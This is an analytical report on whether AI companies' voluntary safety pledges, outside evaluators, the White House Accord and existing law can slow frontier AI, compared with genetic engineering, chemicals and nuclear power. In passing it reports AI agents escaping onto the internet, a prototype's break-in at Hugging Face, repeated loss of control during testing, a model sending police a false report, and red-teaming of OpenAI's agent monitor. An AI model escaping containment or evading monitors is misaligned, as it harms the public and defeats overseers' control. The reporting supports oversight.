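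### What the other companies said and did

Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." He had signed the 2023 open letter but had not joined the industry's own calls for a slowdown. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details "need working through".

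Only Amodei had promised anything. His rivals did not name a rate of progress or a condition under which they would hold back a model. Berkowitz therefore overstated what happened by describing this in Axios as the day when industry moguls "vowed to limit themselves".

Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. The delay may spare OpenAI some pressure from shareholders, but it doesn't limit training.

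David Sacks, the former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show their calls for a slowdown were self-serving. OpenAI had already paused some training in July and held back part of its work on Astra in August. Its only pause since Altman's endorsement came after another agent escaped onto the internet. Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning after the recent incidents, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). There is no public sign that Google, Meta or SpaceXAI has slowed any training for safety.

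Google and Meta have at least let outsiders examine unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving METR access to their most capable internal models and the raw text of the models' reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI, and decided which parts METR could disclose.

OpenAI later let outsiders examine its defences more closely. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. Access like this would help outsiders verify a slowdown if a company ever promised one.

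### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a lab with about as much access as an employee. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing it, and talk directly to staff. This access lets them report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. An evaluator who receives only a finished model could do little of this.

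Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. By 15 October it had also begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members received company equipment and a workspace.

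According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), METR publishes its results and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can remove any non-public information from METR's reports. METR may then tell readers that Anthropic removed something and whether its findings depended significantly on it.

Anthropic used this power heavily in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason for a company that wants the race to slow down, but the removals mean readers must take much of METR's judgement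 on trust.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) questioned one of Anthropic's own risk assessments. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Outsiders who have seen a company's private evidence can now disagree with it in public, which is an improvement on companies assessing their own risks, but they still cannot make the company act.

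Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and that no company uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on a larger scale than Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic agrees that the money should come from a shared fund or from government, but says neither exists yet.

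Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standard for accountants.

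More money could solve the staffing problem. In August, METR said it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. The lack of authority is harder to fix. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can dismiss them.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, raises the more basic objection that there is not yet much to verify. She writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge both the evidence and the evaluators. METR's November assessment was redacted and fell well short of that standard.

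*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports widespread questions about the state of the science. For now, embedded evaluators are probably better at checking plain facts, such as when a company started using a model, than at certifying that the model is safe.

### The 14-day wait

An evaluator could check whether Anthropic keeps its promise of a waiting period. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is experimental, and Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls it a small first step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

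The 14-day wait would do little at today's pace but much more in the runaway case that worries Amodei, because its effect grows as the time between models shrinks. If a model would otherwise take 90 days to produce its successor, the wait extends that to 104 days and slows progress by about 13%. If AI speeds up research until each successor takes only 14 days, the wait cuts the pace in half. However fast research becomes, the wait limits it to about 26 generations of models a year.

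This calculation assumes that work on the next model stops during the wait, but people and older models can continue it, so the real effect would be smaller. The 14 days may be more useful for testing, because many of the checks in companies' frameworks happen after a company has started using the model internally.

The public cannot see when Anthropic finishes training a model or what its researchers use it for. An embedded evaluator could compare the date training ended with the records of the model's use. But the evaluator would need firm definitions. Otherwise Anthropic could decide that a model did not advance the frontier, or use an unfinished version before the 14 days began.

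### The six-week delay

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if needed.

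Anthropic has already done this, rather than promising it for future models, and it may well have set the company back more than the 14-day wait will. OpenAI stopped training after something had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic says it acted in advance. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

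How much the delay slowed Anthropic depends on what it did in the meantime. It could have used the same chips to improve its existing models, or to run small experiments that would make the delayed training run more efficient. Outsiders also don't know when the run would otherwise have started. A company that was late for another reason, such as a chip shortage, could claim it was being cautious. Evaluators could rule this out by comparing dated internal plans with records of how the company used its computing power.

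Amodei believes voluntary steps can spread to other companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in those practices. This could work for embedded evaluators, who don't necessarily slow a company down. It is less likely to work for a delay, because a rival that keeps training gains an advantage.

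### Testing by the federal government

The federal government has focused on testing models before release. It made testing agreements with developers in 2026, and an executive order in June set out a framework for testing models up to 30 days before release. Such a test could keep a dangerous model from reaching customers, but it would come too late to prevent most of the training.

METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release does not adequately manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before it is released. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased prototype, supports this argument.

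### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

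Under the Accord, companies that train and release frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and release. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should also prevent models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
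3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

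None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The Accord has no penalties and set no deadlines, though the companies have since given the White House dates for hiring auditors and adopting minimum standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The Accord gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a model. An auditor can report that the controls are failing, but only the company can act on the report. The board committee could perhaps insist on a pause to fix a problem, but a company's board could already order one before the Accord.

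Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the Accord made self-regulation Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Amodei signed it but stressed that it was only "a start". Sacks defended it, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg argued that the industry needed to build public confidence that its technology works as intended.

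The defenders have a point about audits. Most of the frameworks that SaferAI graded in 2025 scored zero on internal audit, and all six signatories have now promised an internal audit. The Accord also covers training, while the testing that companies promised the White House in 2023 came only before release.

However, the Accord does not specify how strict a company's controls must be. Until the companies adopt the minimum standards they have promised for the end of January 2027, a company with weak controls could pass its audit just by following those controls.

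## How has self-regulation turned into law in other industries?

Voluntary safety rules have become binding mainly where a government controlled something the people following them needed, such as research money or an operating licence. This happened in genetic engineering and nuclear power. The chemical industry's best-known safety programme had no such backing, and in its early years its members cut pollution no faster than companies outside it.

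### Genetic engineering, 1974–1976

In 1973 biologists began joining DNA from different species and growing it in bacteria, and nobody knew whether this could create a dangerous germ. Russo recounts in *Reconsidering Asilomar* that a group of scientists led by Paul Berg called for an international moratorium. In their letter, published in July 1974 by a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, they urged scientists to pause certain experiments and hold an international meeting on the risks, so the pause came with a plan for deciding when to end it. Leading researchers agreed to the pause.

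The meeting took place seven months later, on 24–27 February 1975, at Asilomar in California, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of precautions. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work, while at the highest they worked behind air locks and showered every time they left. For riskier experiments, they also had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

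Some experiments had to wait because no existing laboratory could contain them safely. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying the genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

The design closely resembles the if-then commitments that AI companies adopted almost fifty years later. It also had the same weakness, because nobody outside the laboratory checked compliance. But the scientists asked colleagues to follow it only until national authorities had written codes of practice.

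In June 1976, sixteen months after the Asilomar conference, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines modeled on the conference's recommendations, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. NIH was the main federal funder of medical research, and researchers who took its money had to comply or risk losing it. Companies that paid for their own research did not have to comply. NIH later relaxed the guidelines as the work proved less dangerous than scientists had feared, a possibility that the Asilomar statement had allowed for.

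The moratorium shows that competing researchers can stop voluntarily. However, according to the statement, the new techniques had no practical applications yet. A biologist who paused might lose a discovery to a rival, but had no product to delay or investors to repay.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' trust in the chemical industry was already falling, and by 1990 only 14% had a favourable opinion of it, down from 30% in 1980. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care. The association required all its members, about 180 companies that made most of the industry's output, to join.

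The companies promised to follow ten principles and more than a hundred management practices. The practices named areas to work on but set no targets. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, with no outside check required. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

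In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used the emissions reports that federal law requires from factories, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size making similar products.

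Companies that joined the programme polluted more than similar companies that did not, and after 1990 they also improved more slowly. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme, while the rest of the industry began improving faster.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. However, few companies joined or left during the period, which made any effect hard to detect. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly in the early years. The study could not show whether the programme prevented accidents, the public's main worry after Bhopal.

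The industry eventually added the checks that the programme had lacked. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative as saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included "third-party verification". In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the study with helping to bring about improvements. The programme was still binding only on members of a trade association, so a company could escape it by leaving. Only the duty to report emissions was law from the start, and without those reports nobody could have shown that the promises were not working.

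### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict government standards, but also wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly because they hoped to avoid tougher regulation, according to Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011).

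INPO is a much more serious operation than Responsible Care was in its first decade. In the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026, INPO reports a budget of about $110 million and a staff of about 375, many of them on loan from power companies. Its teams evaluate each plant about every two years, with help from employees of other plants. INPO expected to borrow about 650 of these employees for short assignments in 2025.

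INPO gives each plant a grade and announces the best and worst at an annual meeting of the companies' chief executives. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who wrote a history of INPO, called this "management by embarrassment". If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO goes to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and, as a last resort, can suspend the company's membership.

Suspension from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would be costly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that only INPO members can buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's jointly owned insurer. INPO's evaluations also affect what members pay for insurance.

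The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up self-regulation by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because it can shut a plant down. When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the company, and it makes sure the NRC finds out if the company does not report it. King and Lenox write that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that INPO got a plant owner's two top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

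The industry's record improved. Stoneturn Consultants found that the average radiation dose among exposed workers had fallen by more than 90% since the accident. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because the government was also regulating the plants. Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that corrosion had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Later reviews concluded that the plant and the NRC could have prevented it by following their own procedures.

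INPO also keeps its evaluations secret, arguing that plant staff would otherwise be less candid. In 1985, a review commissioned by the industry recommended that INPO publicly name the best and worst plants. The industry accepted every recommendation except that one. Neighbours of a badly run plant must therefore rely on INPO and the NRC to act on what they know.

### Why industries regulate themselves

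Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that the codes appeared in industries the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy. One careless company can bring stricter laws on all its competitors, so they have a reason to restrain it. The trade magazine Chemical Processing mentions the view that Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, began as a way to "head off an avalanche of regulation".

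Whether the public gains from a voluntary promise depends on what the promise replaces. Suppose a proposed law has a 50% chance of passing, and would cost an industry 100 and bring the public benefits worth 200. The industry's expected cost is 50. Now suppose the industry could start a voluntary programme that costs 20 and reduces the law's chance of passing to 20%. If the law would replace the programme, the industry's expected cost falls to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36, so the programme is worth starting for the industry.

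Without the programme, the public's expected benefit is 0.5 × 200 = 100. With it, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8*b*, where *b* is the benefit of the programme. This is more than 100 only if *b* is more than 75. A weaker programme would leave the public worse off even though it did some good.

If the law had only a 10% chance of passing, its expected cost to the industry would be 10, and no company would spend 20 to prevent it. When the threat of a law is weak, companies make only promises that cost them little. Even these promises may help slightly, because any law they displace was unlikely to pass anyway.

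The public seems to have lost out when American power companies regulated their own handling of coal ash. After political opposition stalled regulation, the Environmental Protection Agency left the waste to the industry's voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water.

A voluntary programme can do harm even when no law is expected. King and Lenox say it may be a "smoke screen", because a careless company can join to look careful. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that companies may also free-ride on the good reputation of others.

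But a voluntary programme can also make a law more likely by showing that the practice is affordable, and companies that already follow it may want the law to bind their rivals. Karnofsky and Christiano supported the early AI frameworks largely because they expected this effect to outweigh the opposite one. The nuclear case partly supports their view, since INPO developed alongside a strong regulator and did not replace it.

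### Four routes from promise to rule

| Route | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A legislature copies the practice into law | In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, required all laboratories there to follow the federal DNA guidelines | The law may preserve a practice that is weak or out of date |
| A regulator adopts an industry standard | The NRC endorsed the nuclear industry's guideline on checking plant maintenance | There must already be a regulator with power over the industry |
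| The government makes public money conditional on it | The NIH guidelines of 1976 | It does not reach anyone who can do without the money |
| Courts treat it as the expected level of care | A chemical company cites Responsible Care to show that it was not negligent | It usually applies only after someone has been harmed |

A regulator can adopt a standard without making every detail compulsory. The NRC requires nuclear plants to monitor their maintenance, and it accepts the industry's guideline as one way to do so. Ellis, a former head of INPO, also says that INPO relieves the regulator of some work by accrediting training programmes.

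In court, an industry code can help either side. King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined Responsible Care so that, after an accident, they could say they had followed accepted practice. By the same reasoning, an injured person could point to a common practice that the company had ignored. A code may therefore protect careless companies from claims if it is lax, but expose them to claims if it is strict.

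California already took the first route for AI when it passed SB 53. Public money would have less effect on the leading AI companies than it had on university biologists, because the companies get most of their money from investors and customers.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that researchers who draw on nuclear safety for domestic AI rules are fairly optimistic that proven methods will carry over. Their optimism seems justified for outside inspection and incident reports, but INPO's peer pressure may be much harder to copy.

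INPO has only 22 members, and a small group can watch itself more easily than an industry of thousands. There are even fewer frontier AI developers. But King and Lenox point out that government regulation had reduced competition between nuclear companies. They could lend one another inspectors without giving away a competitive advantage. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see what Anthropic most wants to hide from OpenAI. AI companies also have no equivalent of the NRC, which could close a plant that ignored INPO. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that when AI companies regulate themselves without an independent certifier, nobody outside can vouch for what they report. Accredited laboratories or auditors could fill that role.

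AI also changes much faster than reactors. Two years between full inspections is reasonable for a plant that runs for decades, but Anthropic revised its safety policy four times in under five months in 2026. Laws can go much longer without an update. Stoneturn Consultants noted in 2011 that the American limit on radon gas in underground mines was 40 years old and four times as high as the level that federal health scientists recommended.

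Finally, the nuclear industry learns from small failures. When emergency reactor shutdowns became more frequent in late 2023 and early 2024, INPO and its members took steps to reverse the trend. AI companies can learn from small failures too, as OpenAI did when it tightened its monitoring after the break-in at Hugging Face. But people might not discover that a model can help someone start a pandemic until someone has used it to start one. Rules adopted only after an accident would come too late to prevent that. Of the three groups, only the biologists of 1974 acted before they had an accident.

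## Can a voluntary pledge be enforced under existing law?

Existing law can punish a company for lying about its safety precautions, but it can seldom force the company to keep a promise to stop training. State attorneys general have the best chance of winning a case over misleading statements, because they can sue without proving that anyone lost money.

| Law | Who can sue | What they must show | Main weakness |
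|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), states and, in California, people who lost money or property | The company was likely to mislead its customers about something they cared about | A company can openly withdraw a promise before breaking it |
| Securities | Investors and the federal securities regulator | The company misled investors about something important | Courts rarely treat vague goals as false statements |
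| Contract | The other party to the agreement | The company broke a binding promise | The public gives nothing in exchange for a pledge |
| Company and charity law | Some shareholders, and the state | Directors neglected the organisation's purpose | Directors have wide discretion |

### Misleading customers

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

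The FTC has used this law to make voluntary privacy promises binding. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order that settled charges that it had broken such promises. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. The FTC could in principle treat a safety framework the same way, starting with an order and imposing penalties if the company violated that order.

A federal case looks unlikely for now. Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, and President Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The FTC would also have to show that the pledge mattered to customers, but someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may never have heard of it.

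California's Unfair Competition Law is broader, covering any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state can sue under it, and so can private plaintiffs who have lost money or property.

Under either law, a false statement about what a company does now is easier to challenge than a promise about what it will do. If a company says it monitors all its tests and it doesn't, the statement is false when made. A promise to stop training is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or keeps advertising it after abandoning it. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was withdrawing its general promise to pause, so it would be hard to argue that the promise misled anyone who became a customer after that.

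### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of the general public.

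The state accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public. OpenAI had said that it monitored its models well and tested them in sandboxes secure enough to contain them. According to the state, the company knew that the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed, and removed safeguards during testing. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give investigators details of all the incidents.

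Published safety assurances are therefore part of the claim, and the state adds that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". But the assurances at the front of the complaint concern monitoring and sandboxes, not the pledge to halt development of a model with Critical abilities. That choice is sensible because the state can check a statement about monitoring against OpenAI's records, whereas even experts disagree about whether the July models were Critical.

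The nuisance claim does not depend on a published safety policy or any other promise. The state must show that OpenAI's testing unreasonably endangered the public. However, courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond traditional cases such as pollution.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organisations lost, and to pay $2,500 for each violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

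The penalty could be large, depending on how the court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but there were roughly 240,000 violations. A court order might matter more to OpenAI than the money, because it could make the company's voluntary safeguards legally binding.

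OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. It said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in. The case is at an early stage, and the state's allegations are unproven.

Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, mainly over harm it says ChatGPT did to users. The state's Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

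### The nonprofits' attempt to halt development

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked the same court for a much more drastic remedy, an order stopping Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new frontier models. Irreplaceable Education Fund filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) with Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. It relies on the same California law as the state's suit but does not ask for money.

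Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people).

The plaintiffs rely more on the companies' warnings than on their pledges. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also list recent incidents, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. They argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their models and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

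The nonprofits may be able to show that they lost money. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can sue if it spent its own resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission.

Winning an order to halt would be much harder. The plaintiffs must show that developing frontier models is unlawful or unfair, and a chief executive's fear of disaster does not establish that by itself. California judges can also decline to issue an order under this law if doing so would require them to settle complicated policy questions that belong to the legislature. An order stopping five of the world's leading AI companies would clearly be open to that objection. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the allegations and none of the companies had filed a response.

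### Misleading investors

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave investors new grounds to sue over its public statements. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a false or misleading statement in the company's registration statement, the document that describes the business to investors. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. For statements made elsewhere, investors generally have to prove that the company lied or was reckless, and that the deception cost them money.

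Securities law can apply to a company's statements about safety. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that, after two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. An AI company that described weak security as strong could face a similar claim if a disaster later brought down its share price.

This law is less suited to a broken promise to pause. Investors can recover money only if they have lost some, and a company that keeps training after promising to stop may become more valuable. By the time its shares fell, the harm the pledge was meant to prevent might already have happened.

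Anthropic also warned investors about the risks at length before they bought shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". An investor who had read these warnings could hardly claim that the company had promised safe models.

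An investor could not easily show that Anthropic's S-1 filing contains a promise to pause unilaterally. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company will host outside evaluators but expects the rest of its plan for pacing AI to apply across the industry or not at all. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement.

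Shareholders might also complain if Anthropic delays a model and they lose money. They will find it harder to claim they weren't warned, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its opening pages that the company must balance their financial interests against the public benefit.

Courts also distinguish between statements of fact and statements of aspiration. Hewlett-Packard's investors sued after its chief executive broke the company's published code of ethics. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected their claim, reasoning that a code of ethics states a company's hopes and does not guarantee that everyone follows it. AI companies could make the same argument about much of their safety frameworks.

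### Promises as contracts

A promise usually becomes a contract only if each side gives something in exchange. When OpenAI publishes a promise to halt, the public pays nothing and takes on no duty in return. The same is true of most pledges companies have made to governments.

American courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. An employee who turned down a better-paid job because of Anthropic's promise to pause might sue on this basis. But the employee would have to show that it was reasonable to rely on a policy that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change. Even if the claim succeeded, a court would be more likely to award lost wages than to order the company to stop training.

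Contract law would be more useful if someone with bargaining power demanded a pledge. For example, a government department or a large customer could refuse to buy a model unless the developer promised in the contract to follow specified safety rules. Normally, only the parties could enforce the contract, and they could later agree to drop the rules.

### The company's own purpose

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects, as well as shareholders' profits. In its filing, Anthropic gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That purpose does not mention pausing, so a director could argue that staying at the frontier serves it better than pausing would, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise.

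Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the public cannot sue to enforce this balancing duty. Shareholders can, if together they own 2% of the company or, once it is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The listing made a suit much easier to bring, because Anthropic has raised $141 billion and a 2% stake would be worth billions. The shareholders would still probably lose, because directors satisfy the duty if they make an informed decision, have no personal stake in it, and do not decide something no sensible person would approve.

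Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders have little chance of changing the company's course by voting. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

State attorneys general have more power over OpenAI because they supervise charities and a nonprofit foundation controls the company. *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* argued that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purposes and asked California's attorney general to move charitable assets to independent nonprofits. California and Delaware instead allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025 on several conditions, one of which gave a safety committee of the nonprofit's board the power to stop a model's release.

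OpenAI accepted these conditions to obtain the states' approval, so it cannot drop them as easily as it can revise its safety framework. The committee has the power to stop a release, but it has no duty to do so at a particular threshold.

### Why companies gain by promising less

A claimant can show that a company broke a promise to "stop training within a day if a model fails this test" by producing the test result and the training records. A breach of a promise to "aim to take appropriate steps" is much harder to show, especially if the company may revise the policy. A right to revise makes it less reasonable for anyone to rely on a promise about the future, and it lets the company change the promise before a model triggers it. It does not, however, excuse a false statement about current practice.

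Anthropic leaves itself room to revise its commitments and to meet them over time. It calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary framework" and has published nine versions since 2023. On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic explains how it is "meeting and working towards" them and does not claim to have met them all.

Such wording can be honest, since nobody knows exactly what safeguards future models will need. But a lawyer trying to protect a company from lawsuits would recommend it even if the company knew what it planned to do. Under laws against deception, a company that accurately describes weak precautions takes less legal risk than a rival that promises strong ones and falls short.

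A company can be sued even over a promise it keeps. Huamani reported that chatbot subscribers claim four companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. The nonprofits' suit uses executives' frank warnings as evidence against them, which gives other executives a reason to say less in public.

A company can avoid most of the deception claims by publishing fewer safety promises, unless a law requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it, as California's SB 53 now does for large frontier developers. But California could still pursue its nuisance claim if OpenAI deleted every safety promise from its website. Vague commitments may also make it harder for a company to recruit people who care about safety.

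## Which parts of the pledges are already law?

California already requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union requires developers to assess and reduce the most severe risks from their models. None of these laws requires a developer to stop training when a model reaches a particular level of danger. However, California can fine a company that breaks a promise to stop if the promise is in its required framework, and the European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market.

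The figures below come from the laws themselves. The European column combines the AI Act with its Code of Practice, a detailed set of commitments that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | European Union: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ FLOP in training | More than 10²⁶ FLOP in training | More than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, as a presumption |
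| Revenue limit for the main duties | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year | None |
| What a company must publish | Its framework, and a report with each new model | Its framework, and a report with each new model | A summary of its training data; under the Code, summaries of its framework and model reports where necessary |
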